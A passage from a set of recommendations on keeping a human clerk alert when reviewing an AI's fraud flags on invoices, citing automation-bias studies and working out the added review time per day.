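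5. **Make "Hold" as easy as "Approve".** When Beck and colleagues required extra typing only from people who rejected an AI's figure, people rejected fewer figures, right and wrong alike. Dropping the typed reason should therefore produce more holds, though not necessarily better ones.

6. **Train the clerk on both kinds of failure.** The practice session includes frauds that get a green light and honest invoices that get a red one, along with a short talk on omission and commission errors. Bahner and colleagues' results and Skitka's support this, but both come from students tested soon after training. How often to repeat it is unknown.

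7. **Plant false invoices with lights of both colours.** No direct evidence shows that this keeps clerks alert. It is still worth doing, because the company needs the results for the next step.

8. **Run the old and new screens side by side and compare both error rates.** This follows from the definition of success. The company should drop any change that makes the clerk reject more good payments without stopping enough bad ones.

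The combination is untested, and its parts could interfere with one another. If 40 of the 200 payments are large and each takes an extra minute, the clerk needs 40 more minutes a day. If a third of those payments go to the second clerk, that clerk needs about 13 more minutes. The company has to take other work away to make room, since students in the simulated plant largely stopped checking once they had a third task.
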